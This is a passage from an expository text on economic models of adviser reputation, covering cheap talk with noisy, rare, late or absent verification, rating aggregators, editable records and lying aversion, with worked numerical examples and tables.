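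In Mailath and Samuelson's model, newcomers compete to buy the reputations of departing firms, as a broker might buy another's practice, name and client list. A competent newcomer is most likely to buy an average reputation and build it up. Inept newcomers do better by buying a low reputation, or by buying a high one and running it down, so a firm with an excellent reputation may have done nothing to earn it.

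Advisers can also escape a bad reputation by changing their names. In *Reputation-driven industry dynamics* (Vial and Zurita, 2013), firms that have done poorly leave the market, and some return under new names. New names then carry the lowest reputation of any active firm, since a firm with a worse reputation would gain by starting again. A client in such a market should trust an unknown adviser no more than the least trusted established one.

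The receiver doesn't need to see the replacement, but still has to check advice against noisy evidence about the state, round after round. Without that evidence, the reputation would drift to $\pi_0$ whatever the adviser did, and the adviser would gain nothing from honesty.

### Records that forget

The theorem also assumes that receivers see every past check. If they see only the last few, they never have enough evidence to be certain, and the adviser always has something to gain or lose.

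Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, studied a seller whose customers see how many times the seller made an effort in the last $K$ rounds, but not the order of those rounds or how long the seller has been in business. The committed type always makes an effort. Pei proved that a patient strategic seller gets at least about the commitment payoff in every equilibrium, even if $K$ is 1.

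The proof relies on effort costing the seller less when customers are trusting. Roughly, if restoring a clean record is worth the effort while customers are wary, keeping it clean must be worth the effort while they are trusting. A strategic seller therefore never spoils a clean record planning to restore it, so the seller spoils a clean record at most once in the game. A customer who doesn't know the date is unlikely to have arrived at that moment. With a starting reputation of 1% and $\delta=0.999$, the chance is at most about 10%, so customers trust a clean record.

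The condition on costs is hard to meet with advice, because a lie usually benefits the adviser more when the client believes it. In the game of truth or reversal, the adviser gains 1 from lying whether the client follows the advice or plays safe, which just misses the condition. A little concern for the client is enough to meet it. Reversing a signal lowers the client's payoff by 3 if they follow the advice and by only 1 if they play safe. An adviser who counts a tenth of the client's payoff as their own therefore gains 0.7 from reversing when the client follows and 0.9 when the client plays safe. Pei gives this kind of altruism as one reason to assume the condition holds.

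Without such concern, the more likely outcome is the one in a model by Liu and Skrzypacz that Pei discusses. In that model, the seller gains more from misconduct when customers are trusting, and customers see the seller's last $K$ actions in order. The seller keeps building a clean record and immediately spoiling it, forever, so the reputation lasts but mainly benefits the seller.

A longer record can even be worse for receivers. In Pei's model, customers get nearly the best possible outcome in every equilibrium if and only if the record length $K$ is below some cutoff. Suppose clients see twelve months of advice and expect a strategic adviser to lie once a year. A client who finds one lie in the record knows that the adviser is not the honest type, but puts the chance of a lie this month at only about one in twelve. The client still follows the advice, so the adviser can safely keep lying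 once a year. With a one-month record, a client who saw a lie would have no honest months to weigh against it.

In Pei's model, customers see past actions exactly, although the results still hold with a small amount of noise. This requirement is hard to meet when an adviser's own signal is wrong one time in ten, because nobody can tell from a mismatch between advice and outcome whether the adviser lied.

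Receivers can also have the full record and use it badly. Pei mentions a model by Jehiel and Samuelson in which receivers think every type of adviser lies at a constant rate, so they look only at how often the adviser has lied. The running example made the same assumption. A patient adviser can exploit this assumption by telling the truth until clients are willing to follow, then lying as often as possible without losing them. In the game of truth or reversal, the adviser can lie in almost half of all rounds indefinitely. The adviser's average payoff approaches 2.5, while the clients do barely better than they would by playing safe.

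### Ratings

A rating system can limit what receivers see without discarding the evidence. *Sustainable reputations with rating systems* (Ekmekci, 2011) models a central body that sees every noisy signal of a seller's conduct and announces one of a limited number of ratings, which is all that buyers see. If there is some chance that the seller is a suitable committed type, some rating system has an equilibrium in which the seller's expected payoff stays close to the commitment payoff after every history. Buyers can infer from a good rating that the seller currently has reason to behave well, but they get too little information to work out the seller's type. If buyers were certain of the seller's type, hiding evidence would not raise the payoffs that the two sides can reach.

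The designer of the rating decides who benefits. Ekmekci also constructed rating systems that make almost all buyers better off at the seller's expense.

In a 2017 draft of their paper, Best and Quigley use an example to show the downside of a full record. Each round, a seller has a new item, which is good one time in three. A good item is worth 3 to the customer, a bad one is worth 1, and the price is 2. The seller knows the item's quality, can say anything about it, and earns 1 from any sale. After a sale, the customer leaves a public review that matches the quality with probability $p$.

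Suppose the seller recommends only good items. To keep the seller honest, customers respond to each bad review by ignoring the seller for a time, which has to cost the seller $1/p$ in future sales. Recommending a bad item then brings an expected penalty of $p\times 1/p=1$, exactly the profit from the sale. But good items also get bad reviews, with probability $1-p$, so the truthful seller's average payoff is

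$$\frac13\left(1-\frac{1-p}{p}\right)=\frac{2p-1}{3p}$$

This is 0.333 with perfect reviews, 0.296 with $p=0.9$, and only 0.111 with $p=0.6$. Customers also lose, because they cannot get useful advice during each punishment.

Judging many reviews together would average out the noise, but this doesn't work when customers see the full record. They believe today's recommendation only if the seller would lose enough by lying today. A seller who was comfortably passing a test based on many reviews could lie with little risk, and customers who saw this would stop listening.

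Best and Quigley's solution is a "review aggregator", which publishes only whether the seller's rating is good or bad. A good rating lasts for a fixed number of reviews. If too many of them are bad, the rating turns bad for a fixed period; otherwise it stays good. Customers don't know when the next test is due, so they respond to the seller's average honesty. In the running example, a test might cover 100 reports, and an adviser with 18 or more mismatches would fail. A truthful adviser would fail about one test in a hundred, while an adviser who reversed a fifth of signals would fail about 98 in a hundred. This threshold leaves room for a few lies, but a longer test can make that room smaller relative to the number of reports.

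In the published version, Best and Quigley state the general result that suitable summary statistics let a sender sustain, without wasteful punishments, any form of communication the sender prefers to a single round of cheap talk. This includes *Bayesian persuasion*, in which the sender commits in advance to the reporting rule that suits them best. For the seller above, the best rule is to recommend every good item and half of the bad ones. Two thirds of items then sell, twice as many as under honesty, and customers on average gain nothing from buying. Summary statistics can also enforce complete honesty, which would give customers an average gain of one third per round. An aggregator makes advice credible, but how truthful the advice is depends on the standard the aggregator uses to test it.

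Best and Quigley compare this with a 2002 rule from the National Association of Securities Dealers, an American industry body, that made brokerages publish the overall distribution of their recommendations. The share of "buy" recommendations fell from 60% to 42%, and prices began to respond more strongly to them. This fits the model only loosely, because the rule revealed how often brokers said "buy", not how often they were right.

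With a rating, each receiver needs to see very little. But the rater must still compare the advice with evidence about the state, and receivers have to trust the rater to apply its own rule.

### Records that the adviser can edit

A record that drops entries on a fixed schedule loses good and bad ones alike, but the effect is very different if advisers choose what disappears. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) models a firm that can pay to erase what it did in the current round, as when a seller bribes a customer to remove a bad review. An honest firm always supplies high quality and never erases anything. Customers see the remaining entries but not how many are missing. If erasing costs less than supplying high quality, a patient strategic firm with a long enough expected life earns close to the minimum in every equilibrium, even if most firms are honest.

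The game of truth or reversal meets Pei's conditions if receivers see the adviser's conduct exactly. Suppose that erasing a lie reduces the adviser's payoff by 0.2. An adviser who tells the truth then gets 0.8 less in the current round than one who lies and erases the lie, and gains only one more good entry. Each extra entry must therefore raise the adviser's future payoff by at least $0.8(1-\delta)/\delta$. Since payoffs lie between 1 and 3, there is room for only about 250 such increases when $\delta=0.99$. A strategic adviser would not build a perfect reputation if it took more good entries than that.

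But when advisers have long careers, a short record is suspicious. If advisers work for 10,000 rounds on average, only about 2.5% of honest ones have fewer than 250 entries at any given time. Suppose nine in ten advisers are honest and all the strategic ones have records this short. A client who meets an adviser with fewer than 250 entries should put the chance that the adviser is honest at about 18%.

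Trust therefore has to grow fast enough to reward a strategic adviser, but it can grow only slowly because honest advisers have such long records. When advisers' lives are long enough, both conditions can hold only if some strategic advisers give up on their reputations and leave a lie visible in their records. From then on, they get 1 per round. They would not choose this if building a reputation were worth much more, so a strategic adviser's payoff at the start must also be close to 1.

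Honest newcomers suffer too, because clients can't tell them from advisers who have erased their lies. Having honest advisers commit to showing only part of their history doesn't help if fewer than half of advisers are honest. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, found a related problem in a single round. A sender who can privately run extra experiments and hide unwelcome results may be unable to get the commitment payoff if the receiver is unsure enough about how many extra experiments the sender could run.

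Whether a record has gaps matters more to a receiver than how long it is. Erasing tips from the record can't mislead a returning client who remembers them all, but a new client would need something like a numbered list of all the adviser's recommendations, kept by someone other than the adviser.

### Advisers who dislike lying

The remaining premise is that the strategic adviser gains from a lie that the receiver believes. In the game of truth or reversal, the gain is 1. If the adviser disliked lying enough that each lie lowered their payoff by more than 1, they would tell the truth even in a single round, so the theorem would not apply and both types could stay honest forever.

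A weaker aversion to lying would not stop the reputation from disappearing. If lying felt like a loss of 0.5, the adviser would still gain 0.5 from each lie, and the proof holds for any fixed gain, however small. An adviser whose conscience keeps them from lying for a small commission may still lie for a large one.

*Repeated communication with private lying costs* (Pei, 2023) examines what happens when receivers do not know how much an adviser dislikes lying. The set-up resembles Best and Quigley's shop. The adviser gains 1 if the receiver takes the favourable action, which is right for the receiver less than half the time. Each receiver can compare all past recommendations with the true states. Pei calls advisers "ethical" if their dislike of lying outweighs the gain of 1.

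If the favourable action is right one time in three, an adviser whose lying cost is known and below 1 can average at most 1/3, the payoff from complete honesty. Advisers can do better when receivers are unsure of the cost, because those who mind lying less can imitate those who mind it more. If the most scrupulous type has a cost just below 1, a patient adviser with no scruples can average almost 2/3 in the best equilibrium for advisers, and one with a cost of 0.5 can average almost 1/2. They would get only slightly more by committing to recommend the favourable action in half of the cases where it is wrong. Receivers would then gain almost nothing from the advice.

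Ethical advisers tell receivers the truth when receivers can identify them. In one of Pei's equilibria, advisers say in the first round whether they are ethical, and those who say they are ethical always tell the truth afterwards. The rest admit that they are not and still get the high payoffs just described. If advisers can only make recommendations and cannot describe themselves, a type with a very strong aversion to lying limits how much the others can gain from lying. If one type would never lie, the other ethical advisers can secure the full payoff from honesty by copying that type, and unethical advisers can no longer hide their lies among them.

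## Noisy, rare and late checks

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson prove that a strategic adviser's reputation fades, but their theorem doesn't give the speed. We can calculate it for the running example, in which honest reports match the state 90% of the time and strategic ones 74%. We can also calculate how much longer a receiver needs to tell the two kinds of adviser apart when checks are noisy, rare or late.

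### What an average check teaches

Suppose the adviser is in fact strategic. Then 74% of checks are matches, each of which adds 0.20 to the log-odds of honesty, and 26% are mismatches, each of which subtracts 0.96. The average change per check is

$$0.74\ln\frac{0.90}{0.74}+0.26\ln\frac{0.10}{0.26}=-0.104$$

The size of this fall is a *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, another name for the relative entropy that limited the receivers' prediction errors in the proof of Fudenberg and Levine's bound. If outcomes really follow the probabilities $P$ and an observer predicts them with $Q$, the divergence is

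$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here $P$ is the strategic adviser's match rate and $Q$ is the honest adviser's. Mailath and Samuelson note that the divergence is zero only when $P$ and $Q$ are identical, and that the average log likelihood ratio per observation converges to the divergence over a long record. Gossner (2011) introduced the divergence to reputation theory in *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation*.

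A reputation that falls from 50% to 1% loses $\ln 99$, about 4.6, in log-odds. At 0.104 per check, this takes about 44 checks, or nearly four years of monthly advice. After those 44 checks, about one strategic adviser in twelve still has a reputation above 50% by luck.

Honest advisers wait longer for recognition. The log-odds a receiver assigns to their being honest rise by only 0.081 per check on average, so it takes about 57 checks for the receiver's belief to go from 50% to 99%.

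### Noisy checks and rare checks

Now suppose a careless auditor does the checking, and each check is right only 75% of the time. An honest adviser's report passes if the report and the check are both right or both wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. The strategic adviser's report passes with probability 0.62. The divergence drops to 0.0146, and the same fall in reputation takes about 315 checks, or 26 years of monthly advice.

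| How often the check is right | Match rate, honest | Match rate, strategic | Checks for a fall from 50% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 74% | 44 |
| 90% | 82% | 69% | 96 |
| 75% | 70% | 62% | 315 |
| 55% | 54% | 52% | 8,900 |

Noise slows learning this much because the divergence between two nearby match rates is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between them. Checks that are right 75% of the time halve the gap, from 16 percentage points to 8, which alone would make learning about four times slower. Each mismatch is also much weaker evidence that an adviser is strategic. With exact checks, a strategic adviser produces mismatches 2.6 times as often as an honest one, but with the noisy checks only 1.3 times as often.

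When checks are rare but exact, each one is as informative as before. If the receiver learns the state for only one report in ten, chosen at random, it still takes 44 checks, so about 444 reports go by, and the strategic adviser reverses about 89 of those reports. A receiver who has to pay for each check would prefer a few exact ones to many noisy ones, since the receiver learns about as much from one exact check as from seven that are right 75% of the time.

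This calculation requires the timing of checks to be unrelated to the adviser's type and report, so that a missing check is not itself evidence. The condition fails if advisers can influence whether a check occurs. *Endogenous Vindication* (2025) makes the same assumption about outside reports on an expert's routine work, which arrive at random with a small probability. When these reports are rare, a client may learn less about the expert and may also wait a long time before the expert is willing to give any advice.

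Noise also delays trust in a strategic adviser who decides to imitate the honest type. In the game of truth or reversal, with a starting reputation of 1%, the limit on the average number of rounds of distrust was 12.5. For match rates of two thirds and one third, Mailath and Samuelson calculate a critical divergence of only about 0.06, which raises the limit to about 81 rounds. They point out that a reputation can nevertheless be worth more when checks are this poor. A known strategic adviser then cannot earn more than 1 per round, while a patient one who the receiver thinks might be honest can still earn nearly 2.

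### Advisers who pace their lies

The fixed lying rate of 20% is a simplification. A strategic adviser could lie less often, which would make each check much less informative. If the adviser reverses only 5% of signals, a receiver who knows this rate needs about 574 checks to bring the reputation down to 1%. By then the adviser has told about 29 lies, compared with 9 for the adviser who reverses 20%. Halving the rate of lying roughly quadruples the number of checks needed for exposure, so the adviser can tell about twice as many lies first.

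A patient adviser therefore has a reason to space out lies, while an impatient one would rather use up the reputation quickly. An adviser who faces poor checks also has less reason to hold back, and so may lie more. The figures of 44, 315 and 444 help compare kinds of checks, but they do not predict how long a particular adviser will last.

### Late checks

A late verdict is as informative as a prompt one, so delay only adds to the time that learning takes, whereas noise and rarity multiply it. If each verdict arrives 40 rounds late, the receiver still needs 44 verdicts, and the reputation falls to 1% after about 84 rounds.

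The receiver makes 41 decisions before the first verdict arrives, and by then a strategic adviser who reverses a fifth of signals will have misled them about eight times. If those decisions are large or hard to undo, learning the truth at the usual speed afterwards does little to make up for the harm.

Delay also weakens the adviser's reason to be honest. Suppose a lie brings a gain of $g$ today and raises the chance of a mismatch by $d$. The verdict comes $D$ rounds later, and a mismatch then costs the adviser $L$ in future payoffs, valued at that date. An adviser with discount factor $\delta$ counts this loss today as only $\delta^D L$, and so tells the truth only if

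$$g\le \delta^D\times d\times L$$

In the game of truth or reversal, $g$ is 1 and $d$ is 0.8, so with immediate verdicts the loss must be at least 1.25, as before. With $\delta=0.95$ and a delay of 40 rounds, $\delta^{40}$ is 0.129, so the loss must be at least 9.7.

The loss is limited because an adviser whom nobody trusts can still earn 1 per round, compared with 2 for a trusted adviser who tells the truth. Losing all trust forever therefore lowers the adviser's earnings by 1 per round from the next round on, a loss worth 0.95/0.05 = 19 at the time of the verdict. If verdicts take longer than 53 rounds, even this penalty cannot keep the adviser honest.

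| Checks | Reports before the reputation falls to 1% | Smallest loss that deters a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Every report, exact, at once | 44 | 1.25 |
| Every report, right 75% of the time, at once | 315 | 2.5 |
| One report in ten, exact, at once | 444 | 12.5 |
| Every report, exact, 40 rounds late | 84 | 9.7 |

Noisy checks are much worse for learning than for deterrence, because learning depends on the square of the gap between match rates, while deterrence depends on the gap itself. Late checks are worse for deterrence than for learning. Two moderate defects can together prevent deterrence. If checks are right 75% of the time and arrive 40 rounds late, the loss needed to deter the adviser is 19.5, which is more than the adviser has to lose.

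A more patient adviser is easier to deter. With $\delta=0.99$, a verdict 40 rounds away keeps 67% of its weight. But if a pension adviser makes monthly recommendations that take 30 years to prove right or wrong, the verdict keeps less than 3% of its weight at the same $\delta$, and the adviser may have retired by then.

### Leaning towards what the audience believes

A receiver who may never learn whether advice was right has to judge the adviser partly by the report itself, and it is natural to compare the report with what the receiver already believed. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) models a newspaper whose readers do this. A high-quality newspaper knows the true state and reports it, while a normal one has a signal that is sometimes wrong and can print what it likes. The normal newspaper wants readers to think it is high-quality, so the reputation at stake is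 for accuracy, not honesty.

Suppose readers think a state called R is 80% likely and a normal paper's signal is right 90% of the time. A high-quality paper reports R 80% of the time. A normal paper that always told the truth would do so only 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), because most of its errors would contradict the likelier state. Readers would then take a report of R as a sign of quality, and normal papers would want to print R even when their signal said otherwise. They cannot all do so every time, because a report of the unlikely state would then prove that a paper was high-quality. In the most informative equilibrium without verification, a normal paper misreports an unwelcome signal with probability

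$$\frac{(2\theta-1)(1-\pi)}{\theta(1-\pi)+(1-\theta)\pi}$$

where $\theta$ is the readers' prior belief in R and $\pi$ is the accuracy of the signal. This is 23% in the example, and would be 5% if readers thought R only 60% likely. The paper leans towards its readers' beliefs even though they want only the truth and it has no political aims of its own.

If readers learn the truth, a wrong report shows them that the paper is not high-quality. The more likely they are to learn it, the more reason the paper has to report its signal, which is its best guess. Gentzkow and Shapiro proved that the lean shrinks as verification becomes more likely and disappears above some threshold. In the example, suppose also that half of all papers are high-quality, that the normal paper shares its readers' prior and that its payoff is proportional to its reputation. The threshold is then about 30%, so the paper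 can be completely honest even if readers usually don't learn the truth. A broker on commission would be harder to discipline, because the broker also earns money from false recommendations.

A rival newspaper can check the first paper's story. If the rival is independently owned, it protects its own reputation by reporting the truth about it. In the model, papers with the same owner always confirm each other, so adding more of them does not reduce the lean.

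The evidence that Gentzkow and Shapiro collected mostly fits the model. Weather forecasts can be checked within a day or so, and when forecasters give a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time. *The New York Times*'s sports editors did not favour the two New York football teams overall in their picks from 1994 to 2000, even though fans might like to read that their team will win. After allowing for the betting odds, they picked the Giants more often than the average team and the Jets less often. Financial analysts' forecasts of company earnings are too optimistic on average, but less so when the announcement is near.

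The earnings evidence is most relevant to delay, although analysts also know more as the announcement approaches. They may also issue optimistic forecasts to win favour with managers who control access to information. Gentzkow and Shapiro also studied local television in 58 American markets before the 2000 election. They measured imbalance as the squared difference between George W. Bush's share of the two main candidates' speaking time and one half. Each additional station with local news was associated with a fall of about a third of a standard deviation in this measure. Adjusting for region, population and income barely changed the result, but markets with more stations may differ in other ways.

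### Experts and quacks

A receiver who knows a little about the subject can use that knowledge as a noisy check on advice. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hörner and Onuchic (2026) study a judge in this position, who must choose between an expert who knows the state and a quack who knows nothing about it. Both want to be chosen. The state is equally likely to be any number between −1 and 1, and the judge sees it with an error of up to $\bar\varepsilon$ in either direction.

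The judge can rule out any message more than $\bar\varepsilon$ away from their own signal, so the quack is tempted to stay near 0, where a message is most often plausible. The newspapers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model lean towards their readers' beliefs for a similar reason. But when both messages are plausible, the judge can favour the more extreme one. The judge loses nothing by this in equilibrium, because the two speakers are then equally likely to be the expert. Favouring the extreme message makes up for its greater risk of being ruled out, so the quack picks messages at random with the same frequencies as the truth, and the expert does best by telling the truth.

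The judge then chooses the expert with probability

$$1-\frac{\bar\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\bar\varepsilon^2}{6}$$

This is 79% when $\bar\varepsilon$ is 0.5, and still 67% when it is 1, which is half the width of the range. No other way of questioning the speakers would do better. The judge is certain of the truth less often: 58% of the time when $\bar\varepsilon$ is 0.5, and 33% when it is 1.

The quack is more cautious if it starts with the better reputation. Suppose the judge thinks one speaker is twice as likely as the other to be the expert, and $\bar\varepsilon$ is 0.5. If the favoured speaker is the quack, it only sends messages between −0.5 and 0.5. So a bland answer from a trusted source is weaker evidence of expertise than it looks.

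Hörner and Onuchic apply the model to people who compare the answers of two AI chatbots, only one of which has the information needed to answer the question. The result depends on having two speakers and knowing that exactly one is better informed, so a client with a single adviser cannot make this comparison.

When the truth will come out on a known date, receivers can also learn from when an adviser speaks. In *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2026), an analyst may make one prediction before the outcome becomes public. An expert may learn the outcome at some point before then, while a quack can only guess. Both care about their reputation before and after the outcome becomes public.

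Suppose there are two periods and two equally likely outcomes, half of analysts are experts, and an expert who does not yet know the outcome has an even chance of learning it in each period. If payoffs grow with the square of the odds that the analyst is an expert, the equilibrium reputations are:

| What the analyst does | Reputation after the first period | Reputation after the verdict |
|---|---|---|
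| Predicts in the first period | 49% | 66% if right, 0% if wrong |
| Predicts in the second period | 51% | 64% if right, 0% if wrong |
| Says nothing | 51% | 56% |

An early correct prediction must earn a higher final reputation than a late one, or experts would wait. But quacks must be equally willing to speak early or late, because a prediction that only experts made would be trusted completely and every quack would copy it. An early prediction must therefore bring a lower reputation until the verdict. Receivers should trust early predictions more than late ones, even though an analyst who makes any prediction looks worse for a while than one who stays silent.

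Quacks accept this gamble only if a top reputation brings a disproportionately large payoff, as it may for star financial analysts. If payoffs rise too slowly with reputation, no equilibrium has predictions on more than one date. When equilibria with several dates exist, allowing predictions on more later dates does not make the earlier predictions less informative, because quacks spread their guesses over more dates and gain more by staying silent. Smirnov and Starkov show that their results can also hold when experts are sometimes wrong, for instance if the final payoff rises steeply enough at the highest reputations.

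### Misjudging the noise

If a receiver is mistaken about how noisy the checks are, they still update by Bayes' rule but compare the record with the wrong forecasts. *Contagious Misinterpretations* (2026) derives the general rule that evidence, on average, moves belief towards whichever hypothesis fits it better. The average speed equals the difference between the two hypotheses' Kullback-Leibler divergences.

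Suppose a client thinks the checks are exact when they are right only 75% of the time. An honest adviser's reports then match the checks 70% of the time. The client expects 90% from an honest adviser and 74% from a strategic one, so the record looks like a strategic adviser's. Its divergence is 0.154 from the honest forecast and 0.004 from the strategic one, and the honest adviser's reputation falls from 50% to 1% in about 31 checks. A client with the right forecasts would need more checks than that to identify an adviser who really was strategic. If the checks are right less than about 91% of the time, a client who believes they are exact will eventually conclude that honest advisers are strategic.

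The opposite mistake protects dishonest advisers. If the checks are exact but the client thinks they are right only 75% of the time, the client expects an honest adviser's advice to match the checks 70% of the time. The strategic adviser's advice matches 74% of the time, and the adviser's reputation rises from 50% to 99% in about 162 checks. Such an adviser could reverse almost 30% of signals and still look more honest over time.

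The client in these examples has some room for error because they think a strategic adviser always reverses exactly 20% of signals. Vong's receivers expect slightly too much of an honest adviser, and they have no room for error because they know a strategic adviser can tell the truth as often as it likes. The explanation that the adviser is strategic can therefore fit any achievable record exactly.

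The adviser isn't harmed if receivers slightly underestimate how often an honest adviser would match. If they expect 89% when the real figure is 90%, a strategic adviser can produce exactly 89% by reversing one signal in 80. A patient adviser then keeps the full benefit of a reputation. Vong proves the general condition, that some feasible behaviour must produce the record receivers expect from a committed adviser.

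This condition covers every kind of result a check can give. In one of Vong's examples, some checks are inconclusive, equally often for every adviser. If receivers wrongly expect slightly more inconclusive results from a committed adviser, a patient adviser again loses the benefit of a reputation. But a sufficiently patient adviser can still secure nearly the commitment type's payoff if receivers give even a small probability to the correct description of how the checks work, alongside any number of wrong ones.

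## When the truth is never seen

A receiver who never sees the state, such as a patient who cannot tell whether an operation was necessary, has only a record of what the adviser said. When the state in each round is independent of the others, the receiver can learn little from this record beyond how often the adviser sent each message.

### What message frequencies show

In the running example, both types of adviser send each message half the time, because the strategic type reverses as many "invest" signals as "don't" signals. Every message therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a reputation that starts at 50% is still at 50% after ten thousand months.

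When the receiver never sees the truth, the identification condition in Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson's theorem fails, and a strategic adviser's reputation need not disappear. In the game of truth or reversal, an adviser whom nobody can check loses nothing by reversing every signal. If the receiver starts 60% sure that the adviser is honest, the receiver follows the advice forever, and a strategic adviser earns 3 per round, more than they could get by promising to be honest. If the receiver starts 40% sure, the receiver plays safe forever, and an honest adviser cannot change that.

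Lies that all go in one direction do leave a trace. Suppose the strategic adviser earns a commission when the client invests, and therefore turns 40% of "don't" signals into "invest" but never does the opposite. This adviser still lies in a fifth of all rounds but now says "invest" 70% of the time. Each "invest" multiplies the odds of honesty by 0.5/0.7, and each "don't" multiplies them by 0.5/0.3. The average change in the log-odds is

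$$0.7\ln\frac{0.5}{0.7}+0.3\ln\frac{0.5}{0.3}=-0.082$$

At this rate, the adviser's reputation falls from 50% to 1% in about 56 messages. It would take only about 21 if the client also saw the state each month, but 56 is still quick for a client who never learns whether any of the advice was right.

The calculation assumes that the client knows how often investments pay. If they pay with probability $\theta$, an honest adviser says "invest" with probability $0.9\theta+0.1(1-\theta)$, which is 70% when $\theta$ is 75%. A record with 70% "invest" messages therefore fits both a biased adviser in an average market, where half of investments pay, and an honest adviser in a good market, where 75% do. Suppose the client thinks there is a one in ten chance that the market is good and a nine in ten chance that it is average. After a long record with 70% "invest" messages, only those two explanations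 still fit, and the odds of honesty settle at 1 to 9. If the market really is good, an honest adviser therefore ends up with a reputation of 10%, and further messages will not improve it.

### Swapping messages without changing the count

Even a receiver who knows the base rate can miss lies that cancel out. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, give the example of a used-car dealer who grades each car "pass" or "fail". Buyers know that 30% of the cars are good and see what share pass, but they can't see how the dealer grades them. A buyer will buy a car that is at least 50% likely to be good. The dealer gets 2 from any sale, 1 from keeping a good car and nothing from keeping a bad one.

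If the dealer could make a binding promise, the best one would be to pass every good car and three sevenths of the bad ones. Then 60% of cars pass, half of those are good, and buyers are just willing to buy them. The dealer averages 1.2 per car. But suppose the dealer secretly fails all the good cars and passes an equal number of extra bad ones. The pass rate is still 60%, and if buyers still trust the grades, the dealer averages 1.5. Buyers can foresee this, so they don't trust the grades, and Lin and Liu show that no car can then be sold.

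A school whose grades help its students find jobs has no reason to make the same swap. If the school gets 2 when an employer hires a strong student and 1 when an employer hires a weak one, failing the strong students and passing weak ones in their place would cut its average payoff from 0.9 to 0.6. Employers who see only the distribution of grades can believe the grades, because the school would give the good ones to the strong students anyway.

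Message frequencies can therefore support trust if the receiver knows enough about what the sender wants. In Lin and Liu's examples, the receiver knows this exactly. A client who is unsure whether an adviser is honest has to learn that from the record as well.

### When how often becomes when

Luo and Wolitzky (2025), in *Marginal Reputation*, ask when a reputation for acting a certain share of the time becomes a reputation for acting at the right times. Their main example is about deterrence. Each round, a new opponent decides whether to attack a defender. The defender gets a private signal about whether an attack has happened, which we can take to be right 90% of the time, and then fights or holds back. Later opponents see when the defender fought but never what the defender had detected. The defender's payoffs are:

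| | No attack detected | Attack detected |
|---|---|---|
| Defender holds back | 1 | $y$ |
| Defender fights | $x$ | 0 |

Both $x$ and $y$ are between 0 and 1, so fighting always lowers the defender's payoff in the current round. The defender wants opponents to believe that it responds to attacks by fighting. If they believe this, they stay away, the defender fights only after false alarms, and its average payoff is 0.9.

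However, opponents can explain the record in another way. If they attack every round, a defender who fights only after detecting an attack will fight 90% of the time, but so will one who fights in a random 90% of rounds. Opponents have no reason to hold off from attacking the second kind of defender. Fudenberg and Levine's bound allows for the worst explanation that fits the record, so here it guarantees the defender only 0.1.

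Luo and Wolitzky get a better guarantee by asking which explanation makes sense for a strategic defender. Suppose the defender detects an attack in one of two rounds and will fight in exactly one of them. Fighting in the round with the detected attack gives a total payoff of 1 + 0 = 1, while fighting in the other round gives $x+y$. The record of fights looks equally good either way, so the defender chooses whichever gives the higher payoff now.

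If $x+y<1$, a strategic defender who fights a given number of times will do so after detected attacks. Opponents can work this out, so they only need to see how often the defender fights. Luo and Wolitzky prove that a sufficiently patient defender then gets close to 0.9 or more in every equilibrium, even if opponents start out believing there is only a tiny chance that the defender is committed to fighting after attacks and at no other time.

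If $x+y>1$, the defender prefers to fight when nobody has attacked. For example, with $x=0.8$ and $y=0.7$, fighting then gives 1.5 instead of 1. Opponents therefore expect a strategic defender to fight at the wrong times, and they attack. When the starting chance that the defender is the committed type is very small, the defender gets only about 0.73, however patient they are. This is the lowest payoff that opponents can force on the defender.

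Luo and Wolitzky call a rule of behaviour *confound-defeating* if a strategic player would strictly prefer it to every other rule that produces the same frequencies, whenever the other side responds in a way that those frequencies could justify. In their proof, they imagine a strategic player who always follows such a rule. Receivers soon learn to expect the right frequencies. If they initially think there is a 1% chance that they face the committed type, their forecasts will be off by more than ten percentage points in at most about 920 rounds on average. They then reason that a strategic player with these frequencies must also be following the rule, since any other way of producing them would leave that player worse off. Because they now expect the same behaviour from both types, they respond as if they were sure they faced the committed type.

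This reasoning rules out strategic players who act at the wrong times, but some players might do so out of habit. Suppose some committed defenders fight at random, just as often as the others, and an opponent always gains 1 by attacking and loses 2 when fought. The opponent then stays away only if it is at least 62.5% sure that fights follow attacks. If nine in ten committed defenders fight only after attacks and the rest fight at random, Luo and Wolitzky's general formula guarantees a patient defender a payoff of about 0.69 instead of 0.9.

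Like Fudenberg and Levine's bound, these guarantees are about what a patient player earns. They don't imply that the player's reputation lasts forever.

### Why talk needs a small cost

Fighting affects the defender's payoff directly, but a cheap-talk message affects the adviser's payoff only through what the receiver does next. Suppose a broker earns the same commission on every investment, good or bad. Over two months, the broker gets one "invest" signal and one "don't" signal, and will say "invest" once. If the client follows the advice, the broker earns the same commission whichever month he or she picks, so honest advice pays exactly as much as picking the month at random.

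Lin and Liu would count honest advice as credible here, because the broker gains nothing by swapping messages. But Luo and Wolitzky's theorem requires a strict preference. When two rules give the broker the same payoff, a strategic broker might follow either, and a client who sees the right share of "invest" messages cannot tell which. The theorem therefore doesn't cover pure cheap talk.

Even a very small loss from lying breaks the tie. Suppose the broker loses 0.01 each time he says "invest" when the signal is "don't". If he is going to say "invest" half the time, he now does slightly better by saying it in the months when the signal is "invest". Luo and Wolitzky show that with such a small loss, a patient adviser can get almost the full payoff from committing to honesty, provided receivers see some chance that he is the honest type and no other committed type sends messages with the same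 frequencies.

A small dislike of lying is enough here because the adviser's concern for the record already limits how often they say "invest". The dislike of lying only has to determine which months they say it in. When receivers could compare advice with the truth, it had to outweigh the whole gain from a lie. Luo and Wolitzky note that the same small dislike of lying, together with a suitable committed type, would also solve the adviser's problem in an infinitely repeated version of Morris's model, where concern for reputation could otherwise stop all communication.

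However, a difference about as small as the 0.01 that breaks the tie in favour of honesty could also break it the other way. If bad investments paid the broker 0.02 more in commission than good ones, the broker would gain by moving "invest" messages to the wrong months. The client would have to know the broker's commissions very precisely to rule this out.

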